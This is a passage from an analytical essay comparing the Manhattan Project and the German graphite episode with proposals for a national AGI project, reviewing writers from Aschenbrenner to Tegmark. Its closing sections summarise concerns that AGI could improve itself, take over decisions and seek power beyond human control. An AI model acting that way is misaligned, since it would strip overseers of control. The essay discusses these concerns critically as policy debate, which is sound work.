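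But he was right about the graphite he had. The table shows the neutron capture values, in millibarns, that physicists calculated during the war, alongside Park and colleagues' corrections.

| Material | Wartime value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite (Bothe) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX, an ordinary American grade | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer, from unusually pure Pennsylvania coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
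| AGOT, the grade developed for Fermi's first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe), 4.9 (Fermi's group, 1942) | 3.2 |

Even after correction, the Siemens graphite is almost exactly at Höcker's limit. A reactor built with it would have had to be impractically large compared with Fermi's.

The Germans also found Bothe's mistake without Fermi's help. On 18 April 1941, three months after the experiment, the physicist Wilhelm Hanle reported that the Siemens graphite contained between two and ten boron atoms per million. About nine per million would explain the whole gap between Bothe's figure and Heisenberg's. Hanle suggested how the boron might have escaped from the ash. By March 1942 he had narrowed the range to between six and eight atoms per million.

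In its review of February 1942, Army Ordnance acknowledged the boron and accepted that carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had measured. It still rejected graphite because it considered further purification "practically impossible". Hanle had therefore supplied the check that Aschenbrenner thinks Fermi's silence denied to Germany, and it did not change the decision. Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's result directly. The army sent reports only to those it thought needed them, so German secrecy may have done more than American secrecy to keep Bothe from correcting his error.

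Fermi's unpublished figure added little either, because it matched what Heisenberg had already predicted. Park and colleagues think Fermi reached it through errors in his method, since no commercial graphite could absorb so few neutrons. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe, Fermi ran the same test on ash and was equally puzzled by the missing boron. Szilard guessed that it had evaporated, but a physicist at the National Carbon Company told him that any such loss would be small, as Bothe also thought.

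The Americans pulled ahead because they found better raw material. Over the winter of 1941–42, project physicists visited the Speer Carbon Company in Pennsylvania, which was using exceptionally pure petroleum coke from a local refinery. In May 1942 a test pile of Speer graphite reached a multiplication factor of 0.995, meaning that 1,000 fissions would lead to 995 more. A larger and slightly purer pile would reach the factor of 1 needed for a self-sustaining reaction. The project wanted 250 tons of graphite by the end of the year and offered National Carbon the highest priority rating in the war economy. Within a week, the War Production Board took over the company's capacity.

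Siemens had also used American petroleum coke, but imports stopped in January 1940. During the war it turned increasingly to coke made from coal, and the German steel industry was short of that too.

One letter suggests otherwise. In 1947 a former Siemens manager wrote to Heisenberg that the company could have made purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, had anyone asked. Heisenberg agreed that this was probably true and blamed the authorities' lack of interest. Park and colleagues suspect that the manager was thinking of heating the graphite to about 3,000°C, which removes most metals but leaves the boron. Treatment with chlorine gas does remove boron, but that method dates from 1947. The letter is weak evidence that Siemens could have supplied purer graphite by the ton, but it fits the general picture of a government that never pushed the project hard.

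### Heavy water and its cost

German officials had reasons to prefer heavy water regardless of what Bothe found. The only large plant was in occupied Norway, and Germany did not pay for deliveries from occupied countries. Popp and colleagues think economic reasons "probably weighed heavily" with the army. The navy, the only service to show interest in the project, wanted reactors for ships, and heavy water allows a more compact design.

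The date of the army's decision against graphite is uncertain, but Aschenbrenner's version is inconsistent with both proposed dates. Popp and colleagues place the decision in May 1940 but also attribute it to Bothe's measurement, which he did not make until January 1941, so at least one of those claims is wrong. If the army decided in May 1940, neither Bothe's error nor Fermi's silence can have been the cause. If it kept graphite as an option until the review of February 1942, as Park and colleagues' account implies, it already had Hanle's correction when it decided.

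Heavy water was itself a workable choice. Höcker calculated that it would multiply neutrons ten times as well as carbon for the same amount of uranium. The Americans built a heavy-water reactor that started up in May 1944 with about 6,300 kilograms of it. Heisenberg's last experiment used less than a quarter of that amount. Germany did not have enough heavy water, and the government had not given the project the priority it needed to get more.

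The story of Bothe's mistake comes largely from Heisenberg. In a 1967 interview he blamed air between Bothe's graphite blocks, but Park and colleagues calculate that even one percent of air would have more than doubled the reading. Even specialists long accepted the story. Reed wrote of "Bothe's error" in *Piles of piles* (2020), but his 2026 paper with Popp calls the measurement absolutely correct. Aschenbrenner was repeating what was for decades the standard account. But his conclusion that the error doomed a German weapons effort would be wrong even if that account were true. Germany had no such effort, and with a working reactor it would still have lacked a bomb design and a plutonium factory.

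### What remains of the security lesson

Fermi was right to keep quiet, given what he knew. He could not tell what the Germans had worked out, and silence did him little harm. Another paper from 1940 shows that the danger was real. That June, two American physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published their discovery of element 93. They had not detected element 94, later called plutonium, but they inferred that element 93 decays into it. German scientists read the paper and understood that a reactor could produce a new material suitable for bombs. This was far more valuable than information about neutron absorption in graphite, but the Germans did nothing with it.

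The most important leak was to the Soviet Union, whose government was ready to build the factories needed to use the plutonium bomb design it received from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. The Soviet case is therefore better evidence for Aschenbrenner's concern about espionage than the German one. But a stolen secret is most useful to a government that has already decided to use it, and by Aschenbrenner's own account, China had probably not yet decided in 2024.

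His case for guarding model weights does not depend on the graphite story. A thief who learned that graphite works would still have had to find the graphite, build the reactor and extract the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it.

Aschenbrenner considers the leaking of training methods a "much bigger deal" than controls on the export of chips, a ranking that is harder to defend from this history. In the graphite case, the Germans had the idea but lacked the material, so the precedent favors controlling supplies over keeping ideas secret. AI may be different, since methods can make up for some missing hardware. The episode also supports his broader case for a government role, though in a way he does not mention. The order that gave Fermi's suppliers priority over every other customer was a forerunner of the DX rating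 that the Commission wanted for AI.

### *America's Superintelligence Project*

Ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Jeremie and Edouard Harris (2025) described what a national project would have to look like in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and had spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces veterans and researchers at AI companies. They mention the Manhattan Project as others' name for such proposals and do not base their argument on the race with Germany.

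Unlike the wartime project, the one they describe could not be kept secret. The army hid Oak Ridge and Hanford from most of Congress, but a data center for superintelligence would use so much electricity that, according to everyone they asked, China would know about it from the start. Another difference is that the government would not run the project day to day. They thought the Department of Energy was the most likely owner, but most of the specialists, including some inside government, doubted that officials could manage such fast-moving work. They would limit the government to general supervision and to security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command.

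Private investors would pay for much of the project. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. The Harrises doubt that Congress would match that in time. They suggest giving investors a share of the profits from models that are safe to sell, while the government pays for the security and oversight that investors have no reason to fund.

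Much of their evidence is about security, and it is more direct than anything Aschenbrenner offers. One researcher told them of a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of it. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let an employee reach the company's most valuable model and copy it undetected, and said they went unfixed for months. A special forces operator estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a $2 billion data center. The center's security lead said the center would then be down for at least six months. Most of these sources are anonymous and many details are blacked out, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

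Harris and Harris also want the project to go on the offensive, with American agencies actively delaying Chinese work on superintelligence from the first day. The wartime Allies did something similar when they sent Norwegian saboteurs, and later American bombers, against the heavy-water plant in Norway, which supplied a German program that was not building a bomb.

They accept that a national project would encourage China to speed up, but believe this changes little because "the race to superintelligence is already on". As evidence, they cite a Chinese commitment of one trillion yuan to AI infrastructure and reports that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. This evidence suggests that China takes AI very seriously, but it does not show that the Chinese government has decided to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner had been more cautious on that point.

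One of their proposals addresses the problem of wrongly believing that a rival is racing. They want much better intelligence on Chinese AI, partly because it could give the United States the option not to build superintelligence at all if nobody knows how to control it. In the 1940s, intelligence on the German bomb program came too late to allow that choice, because the factories were already running.

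### Why other technologies did not get one

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, replied to Aschenbrenner in July 2024. He accepted that investment in AI would grow enormously, that this would produce AGI and that AGI would be essential to military power, but he denied that a national project follows from this. Electricity also spread quickly, gave a huge advantage to those who had it and became indispensable to every army, yet private firms developed it and still supply most of it. The same is true of steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Governments bought these things, often without being the largest customer.

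Tabarrok argues that a state can usually protect a weapon by guarding the last few steps of its production. A stealth bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but an enemy who has both still cannot build one without the blueprints and the engineers. With nuclear weapons, unusually, the government oversees nearly the whole production chain. The question is whether AGI will resemble a bomb, which is a weapon as soon as it leaves the factory, or a raw input such as electricity.

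To support the second view, he cites Aschenbrenner's own evidence that models are "hobbled" until someone adds tools and context. On a test of real software work, GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the problems, while Devin, a product that adds software around a model, solved 14 to 23 percent. If the military value lies in such additions, the Pentagon can keep them secret and leave the models to the market. This part of his argument has held up less well than the rest, because general-purpose models now do far more of this work with much less help.

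Tabarrok also leaves out Aschenbrenner's premise that the first country to have superintelligence would be able to disarm the others within months. Nobody thought this about electricity, and if Aschenbrenner is right, the history of electricity is a poor guide. If the advantage builds up slowly, as it did with steel and computing, Tabarrok's comparison is the better one and the atomic bomb is the exception.

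So far events have favored Tabarrok. At the end of 2026, private companies still build the leading American models and work with the Genesis Mission as partners. But Aschenbrenner's window for the start of a national project has only just opened and runs through 2028.

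## The argument that the race was a mistake

Critics of a national AI project draw the opposite lesson from the history Chris Wright uses. The fullest version of their case, Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), appeared more than two years before the Commission's proposal. It describes two occasions on which brilliant and decent people wrongly believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy for a decisive weapon. One was the Manhattan Project. The other was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, though it turned out to have four.

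Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was writing for people who worry about the dangers of AI and dislike races, but he feared that even they would one day support one. They might decide that a rival had more than a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI first, and call for a "sprint" to beat it. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American output in its peak year, a share equal to about $84 billion in 2022. He thought the most likely case was an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. If China was not racing, the project would mainly hasten a dangerous technology before anyone had made it safe.

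The argument has five steps:

1. Able and well-meaning people sincerely believed that they were racing Nazi Germany to the bomb.
2. Germany had not entered the race.
3. Their belief brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner than they would otherwise have come.
4. The work went on after its original reason had disappeared.
5. A government should therefore demand proof that a rival is racing before it starts a race of its own.

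Eric Ross goes further in Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a reply to a Department of Energy social media post calling for one. He sees the wartime project as a warning about secrecy and national rivalry in general, and wants a worldwide effort to demilitarize technology. Proof of a Chinese program would probably not change his mind, because he believes nobody can win a race to build systems this dangerous.

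The same history can also support a condition on a national project rather than a case against one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development and asks what would make the project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should do this. Among other measures, she suggests a dedicated intelligence body to track rivals' progress, so that the project does not repeat the wartime mistake. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a national project unacceptably dangerous, but they too want to know how good China's models are, how many chips it can make and how many it smuggles in.

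### A sincere belief in an absent rival

There is good evidence that the scientists believed in the race. Makhijani interviewed several who were still alive for *“Always” the target?* (1995). Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, both said they had expected the bomb to be for Germany until the Germans surrendered.

Senior officials were afraid as well. In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the project, reported that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war dragged on, and that the United States might then have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could strike back. That summer the Nobel laureate Harold Urey urged General Leslie Groves, the project's director, to warn the public of a possible atomic attack, but Groves ignored him.

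Ross writes that the German threat had "largely subsided" by the time the Manhattan Project gathered momentum. This is a fair description of Germany, where the army had already given up on building a weapon for use in the war, but the officials who wrote the August 1943 report did not know it. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) maintains that the British knew by the summer of 1942. A Norwegian informant at the heavy-water plant had reported that its shipments went to only two addresses, a Berlin physics institute and a factory in Leipzig. The informant's report was a real clue that German work was still experimental, but it covered only heavy water at one point in time. It could not rule out a graphite reactor, an enrichment plant or a decision to expand the following year, and the Allies did not yet have the information they got from captured papers in 1944.

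Belfield makes a smaller error in saying that Hitler decided against a bomb program in June 1942, because Germany had no bomb program for him to cancel.

### How much sooner the bomb came

Belfield thinks the race may have brought the bomb forward by a decade. He reasons that the United States would not have rushed to build it unless leading scientists had urged it to, and that spending on that scale would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The Soviet Union caught up in four years, but with much help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Belfield believes governments might have had a much better chance of agreeing to control the bomb if it had arrived only in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death in March 1953.

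Belfield is surely right that fear of Germany sped up the work, but his decade of delay is a guess. The MAUD Committee's finding that a bomb was feasible did not depend on what Germany was doing. American leaders also had another motive almost from the start. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that successful use of the bomb might determine the outcome of the war, and added that it would be very serious if the enemy got there first. A country at war with both Germany and Japan might have built the bomb just to help win the war, though more slowly. Belfield's hope about Stalin depends on most of that decade of delay, so it is the weakest part of this step.

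Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the imagined race made people more willing to take risks. Her example is the test of the first bomb in New Mexico, which went ahead despite a small theoretical chance of igniting the atmosphere. But the test took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain why officials took that risk. They had other reasons, which had already kept the project going for months.

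### From Strasbourg to Hiroshima

Drawing on the papers from Strasbourg, the Alsos Mission found in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Groves's biographer Robert Norris says Groves was convinced by about the beginning of December. Norris thinks Groves tried to limit how many of the scientists heard the news, to keep them working.

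Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. In a 1998 interview for the National Security Archive, he said he had begun to doubt the German threat as soon as he arrived and saw how enormous an effort the bomb required. He stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut. Late in 1944 James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him of an intelligence report that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave a few days later.

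*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, describes what happened next. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could show that much of the file was invented. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

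Critics treat Rotblat's departure as the moral center of their story, but it was probably less simple than they make it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's view that Rotblat was partly pushed out. He had refused to take British or American nationality, and Groves did not want people with knowledge of the bomb scattering across the world after the war. In December 1944 a quarrel over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris also gave Chadwick a reason to remove all non-British members from his team. Rotblat himself warned readers in 1985 that he was leaving out personal matters that were not unimportant. The news about Germany still fits the timing of his request better than any other explanation.

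His colleagues stayed, and Rotblat thought that most of them had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it would be used. Among those who did have scruples, the reason he heard most often was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the bomb would work before arguing about its use. Others believed that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project ought to stop but feared for their careers. This account is one man's recollection after forty years. Rotblat had made the opposite choice and had not been free to discuss the matter at the time.

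Germany's surrender in May 1945 is a fairer test of the other scientists than December 1944, because everyone knew about the surrender, while many of them may not have heard what Rotblat heard in December. Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, points out that nobody resigned after the surrender either. He also argues that the government had accelerated the project in December, just as it was learning that there was no German bomb.

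### The new target

By then Japan had been the more likely target for some time. On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb, and most members favored the Japanese fleet in the Pacific harbor of Truk, where a bomb that failed to explode would sink in deep water. The committee also thought the Japanese less likely than the Germans to learn anything from a dud, so the fear of German physicists that had started the project now helped to turn the weapon away from Germany. Makhijani found that Bethe and Seaborg were astonished when they heard of this discussion half a century later.

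Other evidence also suggests that the project expected to use the bomb on Japan rather than Germany. Later in 1943 it chose to adapt the B-29, an American bomber never meant for Europe, to carry the bomb. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb might perhaps be used against the Japanese, and the summary of their meeting does not mention using it on Germany. On 23 April 1945 Groves wrote to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that the target "was always expected to be Japan".

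"Always" is too strong. The talk about Truk took place when the bomb was still a distant prospect, and Makhijani himself calls it a blue-sky exercise. Groves later told a different story. Time's *Historical Notes* reports him as saying that on 30 December 1944, with the Allied offensive stuck in the Battle of the Bulge, Roosevelt was "perfectly prepared" to order an atomic attack on Germany. Groves had a motive for saying this, because he was answering the charge that the United States had been willing to bomb only Asians. The safest reading is Wellerstein's, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that the purpose gradually changed from deterring a German bomb to striking first, and the target from Germany to Japan.

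The Manhattan Project's scale made it hard to stop. At times it used more of the government's highest-priority ratings than all other programs combined, and Congress wanted to know why. A War Department official joked that if the project succeeded, nobody would investigate it, and if it failed, nobody would investigate anything else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Byrnes soon became President Harry Truman's representative on the committee that advised on using the bomb, where he pressed for it to be used as quickly as possible and without warning.

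In July 1945 about seventy scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed Leo Szilard's petition asking Truman to hold back from using the bomb. Byrnes kept it from reaching him, according to Belfield. By then the center of the project had moved from Chicago to Los Alamos, and ZNetwork's *80 Years After Trinity* notes that the Chicago scientists had lost much of their influence. American bombers destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

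### Had the reason really disappeared?

Defenders of the project reply that Japan was still fighting in December 1944, and that anyone who hoped the bomb would end the war had little reason to abandon it months before completion. Using the bomb to end the war had been one of Bush's purposes since 1942, so officials did not invent that purpose afterward to justify the money they had spent.

Some leaders were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat wrote that Groves, at dinner with the Chadwicks in March 1944, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat's memory is the only source for this remark. Brown thought it plausible, and Wellerstein agrees but finds it slightly "too perfect". Rotblat stayed on the project for another eight months after the dinner. There is firmer evidence of concern about the Soviet Union from 1945, when Byrnes opposed sharing any atomic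 research with it.

The reply is strong enough to change the fourth step. The original reason for the project did disappear, and Rotblat acted on that, but the men in charge had other reasons that still applied, and none of them was a nuclear race. Americans had begun the work so that Hitler would not be the only one with atomic weapons, but they used two against Japan. According to an article in CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

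A government that starts a crash program out of fear of one rival is likely to find other uses for it along the way. If the fear proves groundless, the program will have new supporters whose support never depended on that fear. For a national AI project, this is a more useful warning than the claim that Americans forgot to stop work on the bomb.

### What would count as proof

Belfield advises being "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before supporting a sprint. He suggests watching for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, tracking where computing power is and what it is used for, following government budgets, and possibly using spies.

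This rule would have kept the United States out of the race in 1941. Germany was not building a bomb, so nobody in Washington could have been highly confident that it was. Yet Belfield also writes that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given what they could know in advance. When a reader accused him of hindsight, he answered that what they did between 1939 and 1942 was defensible. He complained that better information would have been very valuable in 1942 or 1943, and that the work continued even after the right information came.

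He cannot easily keep both the rule and the concession. Most real decisions, including the decision of 1941, fall somewhere between his 10 percent chance that a rival will win and high confidence that the rival is racing. The history better supports a more modest rule. A government may have to start before it is sure, but it should keep checking and decide beforehand what finding would make it stop.

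Belfield's examples also do not show how often states imagine races that do not exist, because he chose cases in which they did. He acknowledges that states have also underestimated their rivals, citing the American estimate that the Soviets would need ten years to build a bomb. He told another critic that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale and was making no claim about what usually happens.

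His two other lessons are to be suspicious of secrecy and to remember that scientists have power. Groves's attempt to contain the news about Germany and the order that silenced Rotblat are good evidence for the first. The second is harder to act on than it sounds, because the physicists had the most influence in 1939 and 1941, when the government depended on them to explain what was possible but they knew almost nothing about Germany. By the summer of 1945 they knew that the German danger was gone, but they had less influence, and a petition with seventy signatures did not reach the President.

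Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the people who assess China strictly separate from the people who build AGI, because builders gain from exaggerated reports of a rival's progress. Groves ran the bomb project and had also ordered the Alsos Mission, yet Alsos correctly reported that there was no German bomb, and Groves believed it. The problem was that nobody had the job of deciding whether the project should continue in light of the report.

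Her design only partly fills that gap. She proposes a board with legal power to halt a model's training, but she would confine it to technical safety and leave strategy to the government's ordinary policymakers. If intelligence officers found that China was not racing, the board could not stop the project on that ground. Hastings-Woodhouse does want the project's leaders to be free to abandon the rush to AGI if they learn that it cannot be done safely. Barnett and Scher ask who would have the authority to change course, and why people who had gained power from the project would agree to it.

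## The argument that AI is too unlike the bomb

Some critics think AI differs so much from nuclear weapons that the 1940s are a poor guide, regardless of whether Germany was building a bomb or what the Allies knew or should have known. Differences alone do not make a comparison useless. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, explains how such analogies can inform policy even where the technologies differ. A difference matters only if a lesson depends on it, so each one has to be checked against the lessons that advocates and opponents of a national project draw from the German case.

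### Private companies in peacetime

The Manhattan Project was a secret government program in a declared war, whereas the companies that build today's leading AI models sell them to the public. In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) treats this difference as decisive. Quoting his own Financial Times column, he contrasts the "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" of the 1940s with an industry that runs on greed, junk bonds and improvised finance. He also repeats his colleague Esteban Actis's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Actis had written that stopping the AI boom in 2026 would bring down the American economy, which leaves nobody with a reason to slow down.

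Commercial competition is a problem for critics such as Belfield, who want governments to check whether a rival is really racing before they join in. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. If American intelligence found that China was not trying to build AGI, the case for a government crash program would be much weaker, but the companies would still be competing. The physicists of 1939 had no commercial rivals, and without the fear of Germany their work would have gone more slowly.

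A different difficulty for advocates is that their model for getting results quickly depends on a state that can give orders. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, accepts that there is a race to master AI, as there was to master fission. But he thinks governments have lost the chance to monopolize AI, because the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all private.

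In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide more or less alone to release a powerful model. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility, but otherwise finds that it misdirects policy. A nuclear launch could kill millions of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, when other people use it to develop biological weapons, for example, or to attack infrastructure. Chris Wright says that "we" must not end up second, but he does not mention that the winning system would belong to a company.

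The fullest list of differences is in an older paper, *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, which the historian of science Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina wrote in about 2019. It attributes the Manhattan Project's success to five unusual conditions. The basic science was already done, and the technical problem was narrow. Refugees from Europe had brought a very large share of the world's experts to one country, where a wartime government could gather them in remote laboratories. That government spent $2 billion, about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, on a single goal, and everyone involved was terrified of Hitler.

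Parts of this argument are out of date. Martin and Halina saw no AI program with funding on that scale. By 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, investors had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion to one venture, the data center company Stargate. Martin and Halina also considered a crash program in AI a risky investment because nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Researchers still understand them poorly, but they have found that models improve fairly predictably with more computing power, which a large budget can buy. The physics of 1942 was also less settled than Martin and Halina suggest. Fission had been discovered less than four years before the army joined the project, and nobody had yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

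Martin and Halina's point about Hitler has held up better. They call the German project a "dud" and add that nobody on the Allied side knew this at the time. In their account, fear made people work harder whether or not it was justified. An official who cares only about speed could therefore welcome exaggerated fear of China as motivation.

Trump's Genesis Mission order compares a program for scientific research to one that built a weapon. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* points out that he could have cited Apollo or the Human Genome Project instead, and asks whether the country is in a conflict that would justify extraordinary measures. Advocates can answer that Roosevelt began uranium research while the United States was still at peace. But the all-out effort began only after Pearl Harbor, so the record supports early research in peacetime much better than a peacetime crash program.

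Advocates respond to the objection about private firms by arguing that a state can direct work it does not own. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the Commission's proposal as a state-led effort to coordinate private initiatives, and the Harrises' plan also relies on private investors. This answers Poneman's objection reasonably well but not Tooze's, because a government that relied on investors' money would find it even harder to stop.

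### Secrecy and public trust

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in April 2025 on the law and national security website Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue for a large national AGI program modeled on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project took about the same share of American output. But the Manhattan Project was a classified military effort with one product, while Apollo was public and civilian, and it paid for scholarships and school programs as well as rockets.

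Their main worry is that people do not adopt technology they distrust. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has caused 11 deaths in the United States in seventy years but lost public support because people associated it with bombs and invisible radiation. They argue that a secret, military AGI project could turn the public against AI in the same way, and would concentrate power in very few hands. The example is suggestive but not conclusive, because nuclear power stations also became very expensive, which would have slowed their spread even with public support.

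Chessen and Martell also doubt that the United States would win a contest of scale. AI needs enormous data centers and power supplies, and China is good at building them. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. Chessen and Martell would spend public money on spreading AI through the economy, including advice services for small businesses modeled on those farmers have long had, and on research that companies neglect, including safety and alternatives to the current type of model.

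This argument counts against using the Manhattan Project as a model for organizing AI work. It doesn't address whether fear of Germany was reasonable, so it doesn't weaken Wright's warning. It slightly supports critics of the wartime race, who blame secrecy for keeping the scientists from discussing the news about Germany, although an open program can also continue after its purpose is gone.

Aschenbrenner would reply that openness hands the results to China. But the two positions overlap. Chessen and Martell expect the best models to become national assets that need protection from theft, and the Harrises do not expect a national project to stay secret. A government could announce the project, publish its budget and explain its aims while guarding the finished model's weights. The main disagreement is over training methods, which Aschenbrenner wants to keep secret. Chessen and Martell think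 this would probably fail and would slow American research.

Apollo would also suit the advocates better than they seem to realize. It too was a race, and in that case the feared rival did have a program. The Soviet Union was working to land people on the Moon, though it did not admit this until 1989.

### A race without a finish line

Everyone who watched the first atomic test on 16 July 1945 knew that the project had succeeded. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. They argue that the bomb was a sensible goal because its explosion was unmistakable and its use had immediate effects, and that AGI has neither property. They cite a collection of more than twenty definitions of AGI. When OpenAI released its o3 model that spring, some well-known commentators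 called it a kind of AGI, while others thought it was barely an improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden effects because a general-purpose technology changes an economy only as people learn to use it. Electricity and computing took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganize themselves. They therefore think the important contest is over who uses AI best, and they gave the United States an advantage there in cloud computing, digitization and workforce training. They put Chinese companies' models at most six to twelve months behind American ones and did not expect even that lead to last. Hundreds of thousands of people, most of them in private firms, know how to build AI, so that knowledge cannot be kept secret for long.

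Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the same contrast in strategic terms. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. AI is more like engines or aircraft, whose military value depends on how good they are. AI also has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent is advanced chips, whose production depends on a few companies, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers into China. A trained model is software, which people can copy indefinitely. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), governments can notice the movement of reactors, centrifuges and nuclear scientists fairly easily, but can do very little to contain a model once its developer has released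 it openly.

If these writers are right, there is much less reason to share Wright's fear of ending up second. A Nazi bomb in 1943 would have been a disaster because the United States had no bomb of its own to answer it. American companies could probably match a Chinese model that came out six months before theirs, so its release would be an unpleasant surprise rather than a disaster. The Commission's plan would also be harder to justify, because it asks Congress to fund a race to "acquire" something that nobody can clearly recognize.

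The same difference weakens the critics' favorite test, which is to check whether the rival is really pursuing the technology. Alsos could establish that Germany was nowhere near a bomb because a bomb requires particular things, such as a separation plant or a stock of plutonium, and its teams could look for them. A country that wants AGI needs chips, power and engineers, but so does one that only wants better chatbots and factory software. An investigator who toured a Chinese data center might be unable to tell which purpose it served. Without a clear endpoint to look for, it is harder to rule out that a rival is pursuing AGI, and easier to be wrongly alarmed or reassured.

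Advocates can reply that even if the AI race has no finish line, one side could gain a lead that nobody can close. AI Frontiers quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on an "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies would permanently hold the kind of advantage they had after the Soviet collapse. Aschenbrenner's forecast likewise depends on an accelerating process, not on a moment when somebody declares AGI.

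Their opponents do not rule this out. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Narayanan and Kapoor say they could be wrong about self-improving AI and want early warning systems for it. They still expect innovation and adoption to move at human speed, a view that rests mostly on the history of whole economies. Reorganizing an army or an intelligence agency is a much smaller task than reorganizing an economy, so a military advantage might arrive well before an economic one. The main question is whether AI will speed up its own development, and the atomic bomb offers no evidence about this because it could not design a better bomb.

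### Who would control the prize

The day after the Commission published its proposal, Max Tegmark (2024) called it a plan for a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of uncontrolled AI. He argues that a system better than people at all mental work would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. In his view, nobody has a reliable way to give such a system human goals or to predict what it would do, and developers in a race would have no time to solve these problems and every incentive to hand decisions over to the system. He calls the contest with China a "hopium war" because each side fights on in the deluded hope that it could control what it built.

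Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reaches the same conclusion at greater length. Aguirre, a physicist who helped found Tegmark's institute, estimates that the people and money devoted to AI already equaled a dozen Manhattan Projects by March 2025. He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and believes it would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". Some dangers would remain even if the system obeyed its owners, including the concentration of power in their hands.

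Both men would instead build "Tool AI", meaning systems that may be very capable but lack at least one of Aguirre's three properties and so remain under human direction. Aguirre would enforce this with legal limits on how much computing power anyone can use to train or run a model. His plan relies on the few firms that make advanced chips, a bottleneck that Horowitz and Kahn consider temporary and possible to get around.

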